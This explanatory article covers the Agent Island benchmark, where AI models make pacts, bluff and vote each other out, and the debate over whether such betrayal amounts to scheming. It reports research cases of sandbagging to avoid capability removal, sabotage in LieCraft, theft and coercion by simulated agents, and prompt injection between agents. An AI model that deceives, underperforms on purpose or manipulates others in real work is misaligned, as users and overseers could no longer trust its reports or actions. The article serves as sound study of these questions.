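# Agent Island: AI models in a Survivor-style elimination game

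## How Agent Island works

Agent Island is a game for AI language models, modeled on the television series *Survivor*. Seven models exchange private messages, make speeches and vote one another out until two remain, and the five eliminated models then choose the winner. Connacher Murphy, a research manager at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, published the game and results from 999 games among 49 models in a May 2026 working paper, *Agent Island*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first by a wide margin.

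Murphy built the game as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI models. Leading models eventually score so high on most

benchmarks that the tests no longer separate them, which researchers call saturation. Test questions also end up in the text companies use to train new models, so a good score may reflect memory, a problem called contamination. Murphy argues that a contest should resist both, because a new model can always beat the reigning champion and because opponents adapt, unlike a fixed list of questions. The abstract describes a game of "cooperation, conflict, and persuasion" and doesn't mention scheming or betrayal.

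The Russian site takoekino.pro published a retelling on 11 May 2026 under the headline *ИИ-модели плетут интриги, предают и выживают друг друга в игре* (roughly, "AI models plot, betray and force each other out"). The article explains the trouble with static tests and gives the scores correctly. It also says that the format rewards strategic deception. That may well be true, but Murphy's results concern who won and how the losers voted in the final, and include no count of lies or broken promises.

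### Lying to a rival and scheming

In this game, an agent is a language model that acts over many steps by sending messages, giving speeches and voting. An agent deceives by saying or implying something it believes is false so that another player will believe it. Betrayal here means voting against a player after promising not to. An agent can betray without deceiving if it makes a promise it intends to keep but later changes its mind. It can also deceive an ally without betraying them, for example by lying about a past vote but never voting against them.

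In AI safety research, scheming means that an AI pursues goals its developers or users did not intend and hides this from them. That is a much more serious charge than lying to a rival to survive a round. Such a lie does not fit the definition because the researcher running the game wants players to try to win, the rules do not forbid lying, and the software records every word for the researcher to read.

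A model would be scheming in Agent Island if, for example, it recognised that it was being tested and played badly on purpose so that researchers would underrate its powers of persuasion. It would be deceiving the researchers rather than the other players, who might notice nothing. Murphy anticipated part of this problem before running the tournament. Murphy's funding proposal, *Agent Island* (2026), lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as one way the project could fail. Murphy was concerned that it might lead agents to understate their abilities or otherwise change their behaviour.

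The same proposal warns against confusing capability, which is what a model can do, with propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to choose. Murphy designed the game to permit bad behaviour so that it would bring out capability. But a model that plays a clean game may be unable to manipulate the others, or able and unwilling, and its play looks the same either way. A model that manipulates freely where the rules allow it also hasn't shown that it would do so in a job where they don't.

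### One game from start to finish

The game software, which Murphy calls the engine, puts seven different models in a game and gives each a four-letter label such as PXBB. The label doesn't reveal the model's provider, the company that makes it, so players can form beliefs about one another only from what the others write.

A round begins with sidebars, which are private message exchanges between two players. Each player still in the game opens one. Players use sidebars to make deals, and the most common deal in the sample game that Murphy excerpts is the non-vote pact, in which two players promise not to vote against each other. The rules don't enforce these pacts. In one first-round sidebar, two players needed only three short messages to agree on a pact and on a way to choose a common target.

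Each player then gives a pitch, a speech asking the other players to let them advance. Murphy has the software draw a random speaking order, and each speaker sees the earlier pitches. Later speakers have an advantage because they can respond to more pitches, and nobody can answer the last speaker until the next round. In the sample game, a late speaker used this chance to accuse two earlier ones of coordinating their wording. The software draws a new order each time so that the same player doesn't always have the advantage.

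After the pitches, every player secretly names one player to eliminate and writes down its reasons. The player with the most votes leaves. When seven players vote, two who agree on a target in a sidebar can be enough to eliminate that player if the other five spread their votes widely. By the fifth round only three players are left, and any two who agree can remove the third.

Under the rules in Murphy's proposal, a random draw breaks ties. A draw appears to have decided the second round of the sample game. Six players voted, and one who survived the round later mentioned receiving three votes, so the eliminated player must also have received three. A draw can also decide the three-player round. Assuming that nobody votes against itself, either one player receives two votes or each receives one, and in the second case the draw decides who misses the final. If all three voted at random, they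 would tie one time in four.

Secret ballots make it harder for players to tell whether others kept their promises. Players in the sample game evidently see the vote totals, since they know how many votes they received, but the ballots do not carry names. A player who gets no votes can be sure that no partner betrayed them. A player who gets one vote has to work out who cast it from speeches, sidebars and possibly false confessions. Several players in the sample publicly recited their own voting records as proof of good character. Rivals have no direct way to check these claims during the game, although someone reading the log afterwards can.

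The round ends with a memory update, in which the players revise the account of the game that they carry forward. This is partly for practical reasons, since a full game produces a lot of text and each player would otherwise have to process the entire history at every turn. It also means that a player's later decisions may rest on its own summary of a conversation, which can omit details.

Five rounds reduce seven players to two. The rounds have seven, six, five, four and three players, so a complete game contains 25 sidebars, 25 elimination pitches and 25 elimination votes. The two finalists then each make a final pitch to win, and the second speaker sees the first one's speech. The five eliminated players return as jurors, and each privately votes for a winner and gives reasons. A finalist needs three votes to win. A random draw would settle a tie, as in the earlier rounds, but with five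 jurors a tie can happen only if the software fails to read a ballot. Over 999 games, there are up to 24,975 elimination votes and 4,995 jury votes.

### The losers choose the winner

Eliminated players form the jury that chooses the winner, so every vote that helps a player survive also helps to fill the jury. Murphy describes a trade-off between self-preservation and the need to "fly under the radar". Aggressive play may get a player to the final but then make it lose there, because the jurors are players it helped to eliminate. In the sample game, the winner had voted at some point against three of the five jurors, and the other finalist had voted against four.

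One game can't establish whether jurors hold grudges, but it does show that both finalists have to explain their votes to the players they voted against. A finalist can defend its record as principled, or say nothing about it and rely on the jurors guessing wrong. A quiet player who offended nobody may also have done nothing that a juror would want to reward.

Economists used this structure before anyone tried it on language models. Murphy's proposal cites Dean Karlan, a Northwestern University professor and former chief economist of the US Agency for International Development, who used *Survivor* to teach microeconomics in *Three principles of economics lessons as taught by a reality television show* (2017). In the show, sixteen strangers compete and periodically vote someone out, and the last one left wins a million dollars. One of Karlan's lessons is that a person's utility function, which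 describes what their choices aim to maximise, may include pride and honour as well as ordinary things like consumption.

A juror on the television show can no longer win the million dollars, so they have little financial reason to prefer one finalist to the other, and resentment or admiration can decide their vote. Jurors in Agent Island also have nothing to gain, but neither does anyone else in the game. Murphy gives the models no explicit reward for winning, calls the game low-stakes, and acknowledges that models might behave differently if the stakes were higher. It is unclear what "wanting to win" means for a player with no prize to win, which matters when reading human motives into the transcripts.

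### From a funding request to a paper

The project grew out of a conversation with Harrison Satcher, who then gave early advice. Owen Cook, an AI engineer, helped develop the game engine and worked on the part that lets players update their memories. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's staff page *Connacher Murphy* describes Murphy's evaluation of models in multiagent settings as work outside the lab, although the lab lists the paper among its publications and news coverage presented Agent Island as Stanford research. Murphy's job at the lab is to turn research on the economic effects of AI into regularly updated measures.

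Early in 2026 Murphy sought funding on Manifund, a website where donors back individual projects. The goal was $15,000, and the minimum needed for a workable first version of the benchmark was $2,000. In early February, with six weeks left, the page showed nothing raised. Until then Murphy had mostly self-funded the work, with a little computing budget left over from a visiting fellowship at Constellation, an AI safety research centre.

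In the published paper, Murphy thanks Manifund and BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI safety, for grants, but does not give the amounts. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* programme pays up to $20,000 for projects in AI safety or biosecurity, which suggests how much support BlueDot offers, though Murphy does not say which of its programmes the money came from.

In an early version, a five-player game among leading models, with no memory management, cost about $0.67. At that price, 999 games would cost about $670, so one researcher with a few helpers could plan a tournament on this scale with a small budget. Games in the paper's version presumably cost more, because it has more players and they talk far more.

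The game changed a good deal between the proposal's worked example and the published rules.

| | Example in the proposal, early 2026 | Published game, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 5 | 7 |
| Elimination rounds | 3 | 5 |
| Private exchanges | none | 25 sidebars |
| Elimination pitches | 12 | 25 |
| Elimination votes | 12 | 25 |
| Jurors | 3 | 5 |
| Memory updates | in development | every round |
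| Ranking method | OpenSkill (planned) | Bayesian Plackett–Luce model |

The sidebars are the change that matters most for the later argument about betrayal. In the five-player example, players said everything before the vote to the whole group. Without a private channel, they could not promise different things to different rivals and had little opportunity to form secret pacts. Murphy had designed the engine so that developers could add new phases, and had suggested private conversations or a contest for temporary immunity from elimination, as on the television show. The published rules include private conversations but not immunity.

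Murphy's emphasis also changed. The proposal's first goal was to study the "persuasive and manipulative abilities" of AI agents, and the benchmark came second. One question under that first goal was whether agents would try prompt injection on their opponents without being told to. Prompt injection means planting text that another model will treat as an instruction, such as a hidden command in a pitch telling the model to vote for the speaker. By May, the benchmark was in the paper's subtitle and the prompt injection question was listed as further work. The sentence that takoekino.pro quotes from Murphy, on the spread of high-stakes dealings between AI agents, opens the funding request in nearly the same words. The press therefore had some grounds for its interest in manipulation, which was part of the research programme, but the published measurements were of something else.

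### What the logs contain

Murphy released the game logs alongside *Agent Island* as a dataset so that others could study the models' behaviour. The log of the sample game has 251 events and about 221,000 characters, or roughly 37,000 words. It contains the players' private messages, their statements to the whole group, and the reasons they gave for their votes. Readers can compare these to check whether a player broke a private promise when voting.

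The written reasons call for some care because they are also text from the model, and a model may give a reason that had little to do with its choice. Still, some are unusually frank, and few studies of human bargaining have anything like them. Before voting, one player in the sample went through its possible targets one at a time, noting which choice would break an understanding and which would protect its main ally.

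Murphy ran two analyses on the votes and outcomes in the logs, neither of which requires anyone to decide whether a given sentence was a lie. The first ranks the models with a Plackett–Luce model, in which a player's chance of winning is its skill divided by the summed skill of all the players in the game. If one player has skill 4 and the six others have skill 1 each, the strong player's chance is 4 in 10. The ranking lists each model's posterior mean skill, the average estimate of its skill after taking the game results into account. The second analysis examines the final vote for same-provider preference, a juror's extra tendency to vote for a finalist made by the juror's own provider.

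The paper's appendix prints only excerpts from one sample game. Murphy left out which model was behind each label, so readers cannot tell from the excerpts whether a particular company's model kept its word. The appendix includes votes only where the software could read the player's choice. Murphy also acknowledges that releasing the logs carries a risk, because transcripts that help researchers study persuasion between AI agents could also help someone make agents more persuasive. Murphy thinks the game's low stakes and its lack of human participants and real-world actions reduce this risk but do not eliminate it.

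The February proposal linked to a public code repository on GitHub with the version of the engine Murphy was using at the time. In its listing of the paper, the Stanford lab announced the release of the logs but did not mention code for the seven-player game. Anyone can therefore reanalyse the games Murphy ran, but an outside group might have to build on the early engine or write its own to run new games under the published rules.

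## The view that the contest is a lasting benchmark

Murphy expects Agent Island to outlast fixed tests because it has no list of questions to leak and no perfect score to reach. Each player has to respond to what six other models write and how they vote, which differs in every game. The opponents also improve as AI does, so the game should get harder without anyone writing new material.

### How fixed tests wear out

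In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability since 2024. The test's 500 tasks each ask a model to resolve a real issue in open-source Python software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over 15 turns to find out whether they remembered leaked tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

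The test had flawed tasks as well as leaks. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI had engineers check 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently. They found that 59.4% of these had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, so no model could reach the highest scores, however good it was. Epoch AI, an independent research institute, also labels the test flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

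OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but leading models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and retracted the recommendation. Solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, so the top model must have passed some broken ones. This is possible because some of the broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete repair passes.

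Keeping the questions private doesn't solve the problem. ARC-AGI-3 gives a model unfamiliar puzzle environments without instructions and measures how efficiently it works out what to do. Its organiser, ARC Prize, ranks models on a semi-private set. The leading model scored 0.50% earlier in 2026, R&D World reported. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 62.7% with the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects, so the test still has a fair amount of room to measure improvement under that set-up.

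*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. The eight with private test questions were no less saturated than the 52 with public ones. Eight is a small sample, but the result makes sense, because hiding the questions prevents memorisation but doesn't stop models from improving.

Test makers can always write new questions, but this makes scores hard to compare. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities had affected the result, so it built a version from the previous three months' vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 39.0% on that version, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The scores alone can't show whether the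 models did worse because they could no longer rely on memory or because the new vulnerabilities were harder.

### From Dynabench and Chatbot Arena to a game

Researchers had already tried tests that change as models improve. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented a platform on which people write examples that a current model gets wrong. Other people confirm the errors, researchers train a stronger model on the collected examples, and the next round targets that model. Kiela and colleagues wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened with GLUE, a set of language tests that saturated within a year although its makers had thought it beyond current methods.

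The approach exposed weaknesses in models that scored over 90% on older tests of whether one sentence follows from another. These models could not get above 50% on the later rounds of a collection built this way. But the approach depends on human work, which gets more expensive as models improve because fewer attempts to fool them succeed. Examples in that collection cost close to $1 each, compared with about $0.50 for a comparable ordinary example.

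*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a site that ranks models without an answer key. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for contests between two players. Murphy's Plackett–Luce model extends the same idea to seven players. Murphy credits Chatbot Arena with inspiring Agent Island.

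Agent Island keeps Dynabench's idea that new test material should come from someone trying to beat the model, and Chatbot Arena's idea of ranking models by contests, but it replaces the people with models. Opponents produce the difficult material and eliminated opponents choose the winner, so a researcher can run a tournament without recruiting volunteers. Players can also act against each other directly, for example by persuading a rival's allies to vote the rival out, whereas in Chatbot Arena neither model can interfere with the other's answer.

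Without human judges, though, the ranking measures success with other language models. A speech that wins over five AI jurors might not persuade a person. Chiang and colleagues compared their visitors' votes with those of expert raters and found good agreement. Murphy reports no such check on the jurors, but researchers could do one fairly easily by showing people the final speeches and a summary of the game and seeing whether they choose the same winner as the jurors.

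### If the best models level off

Murphy concedes that the benchmark could saturate if new models stop gaining skill, because the top models would then win about equally often. Seven equally good players, for example, would each win about one game in seven. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated when nobody can reliably tell the top models apart, and saturated only when those models are also close to the highest achievable score. By these definitions, a tie at the top of Agent Island might be only stagnation, and it would end as soon as a better model arrived. The tie would also be informative, because it would suggest that AI companies had stopped making progress at this kind of contest.

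That defence assumes the game always leaves room for better play. Agent Island's scoring has no maximum, but whether a new model can always win is an open question. Tic-tac-toe ratings have no maximum either, yet nobody can beat a perfect player. Agent Island probably also has a limit on how far better play can help. Just before the final, two players who agree can remove the third, however well it has played. In earlier rounds, a player who looks dangerous gives the others a reason to combine against it. Random draws also settle some rounds.

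An apparent tie might also mean that the researcher has run too few games. Suppose one model has 10% more skill than six equal rivals. It would win about 15.5% of its games, compared with 14.3% if all seven were equal. Detecting a difference that small between two models would take more than 6,000 games for each, by a rough calculation. Every model in Murphy's tournament played fewer than 300. Murphy notes that rewarding only the winner slows measurement, and that a scoring method using the full order of finish would be faster.

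If the leaders appeared to tie, extra games would show whether the tie was real. A researcher could also enter an unusually strong player, such as a skilled human or a model with far more time to think. If that player regularly beat the tied leaders, the game could still distinguish stronger players from them.

### Comparing scores across years

The scores are relative, so if every model in the pool improved equally, they would show no progress. A new model that beats last year's champion is better at the game, but its score doesn't show how much more persuasive it is by any outside measure. Relative scores are enough for many purposes, such as choosing the stronger of two models. Tracking whether AI is becoming dangerously persuasive requires more, such as experiments that measure how often the same models change people's minds.

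Relative scores can still be used to compare an old model with a new one it never played, if both have played many games against a third. Murphy's funding proposal relied on a scoring system that could handle "model releases and discontinuations" in this way. The comparison is valid only if a model's skill can be expressed as a single number that doesn't depend on which other models are in the game.

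The contest may not be a lasting benchmark, because a model's results could depend on which other models are in the pool. During the tournament, Murphy removed some models because they kept losing, cost too much or had unreliable providers, although their earlier games still count. A model that is good at leading gullible players might do badly among suspicious ones, so removing weak players could lower its chances even if the model hasn't changed. Murphy acknowledges that the scoring ignores such effects, and that jurors' preference for models from their own provider suggests these effects matter.

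Kiela and colleagues dealt with a similar worry about Dynabench. They warned of cyclical "progress", in which new models handle the latest examples but forget how to handle earlier ones, and advised testing on all the old rounds as well as the newest. They also addressed the problem of comparing scores on a changing test, pointing out that machine translation researchers already accept that competition scores from different years aren't comparable. That is a reasonable answer for a yearly competition, but a benchmark without comparable scores can't provide the long record of progress that Murphy wants.

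A better answer would be to keep some players in the pool unchanged for years. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides evidence that this can work. The paper studies 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For fourteen pairs that people compared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Since the models were the same, the voters had apparently become harder to please. Their preferences between the paired models showed no trend in 2024. When the researchers estimated the shift in standards from other unchanged models and subtracted it, the average rise fell from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

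Agent Island needs fixed reference models even more than Chatbot Arena does, because its judges are also players and change whenever the pool changes. The references would have to be models that researchers can store and run themselves, since providers withdraw the models they host. DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4, which both played in the tournament, would qualify. Each new model would play some of its games against the same six references under unchanged rules. It would then face the same opponents and jurors as earlier models, so a higher win rate in those games would reflect a better player.

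Fixed references would bring back some of the weaknesses of a fixed test, because developers could train against them and strong models would eventually beat them nearly every time. That second problem would take a while to develop, since a model facing six equal references would need six times their skill to win half its games, 54 times to win 90%, and 594 times to win 99%. Researchers could add stronger references while the old ones were still useful, so that the generations overlapped. After a few years, they could check whether scores from ordinary games predicted how models did against the references. If they didn't, researchers should not compare scores from different years.

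### Learning the game from its own logs

The published logs show which speeches, deals and votes led to a win. They total about 220 million characters if the sample game is typical, and AI companies could easily include them in training data, by accident or on purpose.

Old game logs would help a model much less than a leaked answer key. A model that has memorised a software repair can reproduce it, but a memorised speech may fail against different opponents. Chess players also study past games to improve, which isn't considered cheating. Even so, a model can learn to do well on a type of test without memorising its contents. *Evaluating from Benign to Dynamic Adversarial* (Chen, Zhang and Zhai, 2026) raises this concern and also presents an elimination contest for 52 models, which it calls "never-saturating". In Murphy's sample game, both finalists told the jury that their play was auditable.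 A model trained on the logs might learn to make that claim regardless of how it had played.

A developer could also train a model on the game directly, rewarding it for every win over thousands of games. Murphy plans to release the software for running new games after peer review, which would make this easier. Adaptive opponents are only a partial defence. Players adjust to one another during a game, but the underlying models don't learn from one game to the next, so a trick that works on a particular model will probably keep working until the provider replaces that model. Rival developers could train their models to resist the trick. The contest would then stay competitive, but the ranking might increasingly reflect how much each company had trained its models on the game.

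To detect this, researchers could use the engine's adjustable phases to create a secret second set of rules and run the same models under both sets. A model that ranked high under the published rules and much lower under the secret ones would have learned the format more than the general skill. To test the effect of the logs alone, researchers could train one copy of an open model on them and another on the same amount of unrelated conversation, then enter both copies in new games under each set of rules. If the copy trained on the logs did better only under the published rules, the logs would have contaminated the benchmark, but if it did better under both, it would have learned something more general about winning votes.

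## Two readings of the alliances and broken promises

The logs are also evidence about how AI models treat one another, but people interpret them differently. One view is that the game reveals behavior that ordinary tests miss. The news site Decrypt took this view in its May 2026 report, and takoekino.pro went further with its headline about plotting and betrayal. The other view is that the models are playing the game Murphy gave them, and that a bluff by a model is no more sinister than one by a *Survivor* contestant.

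### What a rival adds to a test

Most tests give one model one task, with no competitors, no one who remembers how it behaved before, and no promises it could gain by breaking. A model could therefore pass every such test and still treat rivals ruthlessly.

Murphy argues that fixed tests don't adequately capture what happens when agents have incompatible goals. The questions in the funding proposal were how power would shift between competing agents, whether some systems would be especially good at manipulating other AIs, and what strategies agents would adopt. The paper lists more questions for further work: whether groups of collaborating models form, whether each company's models have a recognisable style of play, and whether some models are more vulnerable to prompt injection than others. Most of these questions can't be answered for a model on its own, because the answers depend on the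 other players.

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes much of the research on AI deception for studying a single agent under little or no oversight, although deployed models are likely to deal with other agents.

A simulation by the New York company Emergence AI offers some support. *Grok-powered AI society collapsed in 4 days in experiment by Emergence AI* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the company created five virtual worlds, each with ten agents that had the same roles, tools and starting conditions. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes in a world of their own, but in a world with a mixture of models, Claude agents took up theft and coercion. A test of Claude alone would have missed this behaviour. However, there seems to have been only one world of each kind, so chance may explain part of the difference, and the Claude agents may have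 been copying the other agents or retaliating against them. A mixture of models is also not necessary for crime, since Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days in a world of their own.

Live Science asks in the headline of *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* whether agents would do the same in the real world. People who think the models are just playing a game doubt that anyone can answer that from a simulation.

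### Playing by the rules

Every player has to vote against someone in every round, so a player that has promised every remaining rival not to vote against them must break one of those promises, whatever its character. When three players remain, two such promises are enough to cause this. A player could avoid the problem by promising less, so the rules don't excuse every betrayal. Still, a large number of broken pacts may partly reflect how often the format makes players choose between allies.

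Murphy acknowledges that the game's fairly rigid rules may restrict agents more than real competition would. For example, a purchasing agent that distrusts a supplier could walk away, insist on a contract or alert a person, but Agent Island offers no such options. The game's low stakes might also make a model lie more freely, because the lie harms nobody, or less freely, because it has little to gain.

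The most important limitation here is the risk of confusing capability (what models can do) with propensity (what they tend to do), which Murphy considers common in tests of dangerous capabilities. For prompt injection, Murphy plans to test the two separately, first checking whether agents try it unprompted and then whether a prompt can get them to.

*LieCraft* shows that a model's capability can be a poor guide to its propensity to deceive. Five models play three missions, and before each one, every model secretly chooses to cooperate or to sabotage the mission and hide it from the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, chose sabotage only about 5% of the time, but it won nearly half the games in which it did so and ranked first of twelve models for overall skill. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose sabotage about 80% of the time and ranked second from last.

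Olson and colleagues also explain why games may mislead. Scholars of play call the space in which players suspend ordinary social rules the "magic circle", and a model that recognises a game may behave in ways it wouldn't elsewhere. *LieCraft* makes it possible to check this, because its rules stay the same while the story changes from a fantasy quest to, say, a hospital deciding which patients to treat first. Across the twelve models, the published rates average out at about 40% sabotage in the fantasy version and 25% in the eight versions about ordinary institutions, business and family life. (This leaves out a version about criminals, in which the moral roles are reversed.)

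Claude's results fit the magic-circle idea well. Claude chose sabotage 24% of the time in the fantasy version and no more than 2% in any of those eight. But Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, chose it 15% of the time in the fantasy version and 88% in the policing version. A game-like story seems to make some models, but not others, more willing to sabotage, so a model that betrays its allies in a game may not behave better in a serious setting. All the versions award points, so the models may have recognised them all as games.

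### Lessons from talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) made a broader case for caution ten months before Agent Island appeared. The twelve researchers, all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers at the time collected feats like this without working out how often they would happen by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

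Summerfield and colleagues think that scheming research relies too much on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes its results in exaggerated language. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the hiring website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep bots out. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In another study, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that models that simply follow instructions would also do this.

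They also argue that a menacing story can make ordinary behaviour look alarming. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying a shutdown order seems to be fighting for survival, but nobody would worry if conflicting instructions made it waver between recommending two desserts. Researchers could test Agent Island similarly by having seven models, each backing a different restaurant, eliminate one another's choices under the same rules. If the models broke promises about as often as in the original game, the *Survivor* setting would explain little of the betrayal.

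Their version of the role-play objection compares a model to an actor. An actor can convincingly play a gangster who betrays his friends, but this doesn't tell us how the actor behaves off stage. The comparison only partly fits Agent Island, because actors all know the script, whereas a player that receives a false promise in a sidebar may believe it and lose the game. If the promise was a deliberate lie, the deception was as real as a poker player's bluff. The objection does weaken inferences from how models behave in the game to how they behave elsewhere. But poker players usually know when the game is over, and it isn't clear that a language model would separate the game from real life in the same way, for instance when bargaining over a real contract.

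Summerfield and colleagues also set a demanding standard for deception, which requires a model to mislead another agent while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. Agent Island's logs could help show this when they include the model's step-by-step reasoning, which some providers expose. But that reasoning, like the written reasons for votes, may not reflect everything behind a choice, so even an explicit plan to lie is only suggestive evidence of deception.

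### What scheming researchers say in reply

One could reply that capability is dangerous whatever a model's inclinations. Summerfield and colleagues agree that it creates a risk but consider the risk much less serious, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do. This is reassuring only if those people mean well. A fraudster could tell a compliant model to manipulate other companies' agents, and a model that was better at Agent Island might be more useful to the fraudster.

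Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming. Critics have complained that its researchers told the models to scheme. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hobbhahn said that Apollo's best-known early experiments gave models a strong goal because they were meant to measure whether models could scheme. Earlier models couldn't work out that deceiving people would serve such a goal, so it was significant that newer ones could. Apollo has since moved towards measuring how inclined models are to scheme, including with tests that supply no goal. In one, a model finds out that researchers will remove its mathematical ability if it does too well, and some models then get sums wrong on purpose.

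Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the theoretical arguments about scheming, notes that the prompt for this test explicitly asked the model to do its best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored notably lower anyway, even when it had no chance to reason in writing first. This is much closer to acting against a user's wishes than breaking a pact in Agent Island is, because the players there have no user to disobey.

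Carlsmith also argues that if a strongly worded prompt, such as one containing "Nothing else matters", can get a model to set its values aside, the model has a kind of propensity to scheme, and that developers can't assume nobody will write such a prompt. By the same argument, a model that breaks its word under ordinary competitive rules has a propensity to do so under such rules, and plenty of business is competitive. The argument doesn't show that the model would also break its word to the people it works for.

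Hobbhahn calls role-play "a very relevant confounder". In work with OpenAI, Apollo tried to address it by reading thousands of transcripts and counting only those in which the model clearly reasoned about a covert action and then took it. This is good evidence that the researchers weren't misreading muddled text, but weaker evidence against role-play, since a model acting out a science fiction plot could also reason clearly about deceiving people.

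Carlsmith thinks the important question is what the model is imitating. It might be copying the scheming AIs that people write about, or it might be acting as a helpful assistant whose own values give it a reason to scheme. Carlsmith guessed that the models in the experiments weren't directly copying scheming AIs, and suggested tracing the behaviour back to the training data to find out. In Agent Island, the timing of betrayals might help distinguish imitation from strategy. A model that copies television contestants would probably betray allies at dramatic moments, whether or not it helped. If a model had worked out how to win, its betrayals should come mostly in rounds where its vote could change the result.

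Apollo Research's *We Need A Science of Scheming* (2026) concedes that the evidence so far comes from specific experiments and that scientists do not agree on how likely advanced AI is to scheme. Its main concern is that training will reinforce misrepresenting information if this helps a model complete long tasks and the grader doesn't notice. This complicates the defence that models in Agent Island only do what the game rewards. A habit of doing whatever earns a reward is harmless in a game, but it could do damage in a job where the reward doesn't match what the user wants.

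Other researchers have responded with different methods. *SchemeArena* (2026) separately measures whether agents scheme voluntarily and whether they can scheme successfully with guidance, which is close to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for. It also checks whether reasoning about scheming leads to action. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) accept that experiments may be artificial and can't show how common scheming is in real use, so they searched posts on X and counted 698 "scheming-related" incidents in five months. The count includes open disobedience as well as scheming, and they acknowledge that some posts may not be authentic.

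### Three claims in one headline

A headline about scheming models can suggest that models can manipulate others, that they do so when a game permits it, or that they do so against their users' wishes. The two sides disagree mainly about what the second claim implies and whether Agent Island provides any evidence for the third.

| Claim | Those who think the game exposes hidden conduct | Those who think the models are just playing |
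|---|---|---|
| Models can manipulate | Assert it, and want to measure how well | Mostly accept it; Summerfield and colleagues agree that models can deceive when instructed |
| Models do so when a game permits it | Assert it, and see it as a fact about the models | Expect it, and see it as a result of the rules |
| Models do so against their users' wishes | Headlines imply it; Murphy does not claim it | Deny that a game can show it, without ruling it out |

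Researchers, like journalists, can blur these claims. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) uses the word "scheming" for deception between models in simple games. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses it for a model that pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda. A reader who sees the word in both could easily mistake a model bluffing a rival in a game for one working against its developer.

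Agent Island's results support even the claim about capability only indirectly. A player must be persuasive to win, but it can persuade honestly, by keeping its promises and giving good reasons, so a high rank doesn't show that a model is good at manipulation. To show that, you would need to find the lies in the logs and check whether they changed any votes.

Finding lies that changed votes would also support the claim that models manipulate when a game permits it. It wouldn't support the claim about users' wishes, because nobody in the game has told the players to be honest. A small rule change could test that claim by giving each player an instruction from an imaginary owner to keep every promise, even if that meant losing. A player that then secretly broke a pact and lied about it to its owner would be much closer to scheming, though a sceptic could still say that the owner was just another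 character in the game.

### The facts in dispute

It is hard to tell whether players broke promises, because some pacts in the sample game covered only one round or allowed exceptions. A player that votes against a former partner after a one-round pact expires hasn't broken a promise.

A count of broken promises also needs a comparison, as Terrace's work with Nim showed. Suppose a player makes a pact with one partner for the whole game and then votes at random. It would vote against its partner one time in six when seven players remain, and one time in two when three remain. If both lasted through all five elimination rounds, the chance that it never voted against its partner would be roughly 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or one in six. So a player with no treacherous intentions would break the pact about five times in six. Real models that broke such pacts half the time would be far more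 loyal than chance, even though a journalist could call them treacherous.

It also matters whether the models that betray allies in games are the same ones that mislead people during real work. If they are, developers could use the game as an early warning. Otherwise, a model's record on Agent Island would be of little use to a prospective user deciding whether to trust it.

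## Who broke promises in the published game

Murphy's appendix describes one game in enough detail to check some of the players' promises against their votes. PXBB beat XTFR in the final. Earlier in the game, PXBB probably broke a promise not to vote against QSZX, and XTFR may have broken a promise to ZJLW. Both judgements depend on private conversations that Murphy did not print. Every checkable claim that players made about their own votes was true.

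### Reconstructing the votes

The appendix prints only the five ballots from round 3. Most of the other votes are known from speeches. Both finalists listed all their votes for the jury, and during round 3, ZJLW and QSZX described their early votes. In the table, "said" marks a vote the voter reported, and "deduced" marks one worked out from the vote totals.

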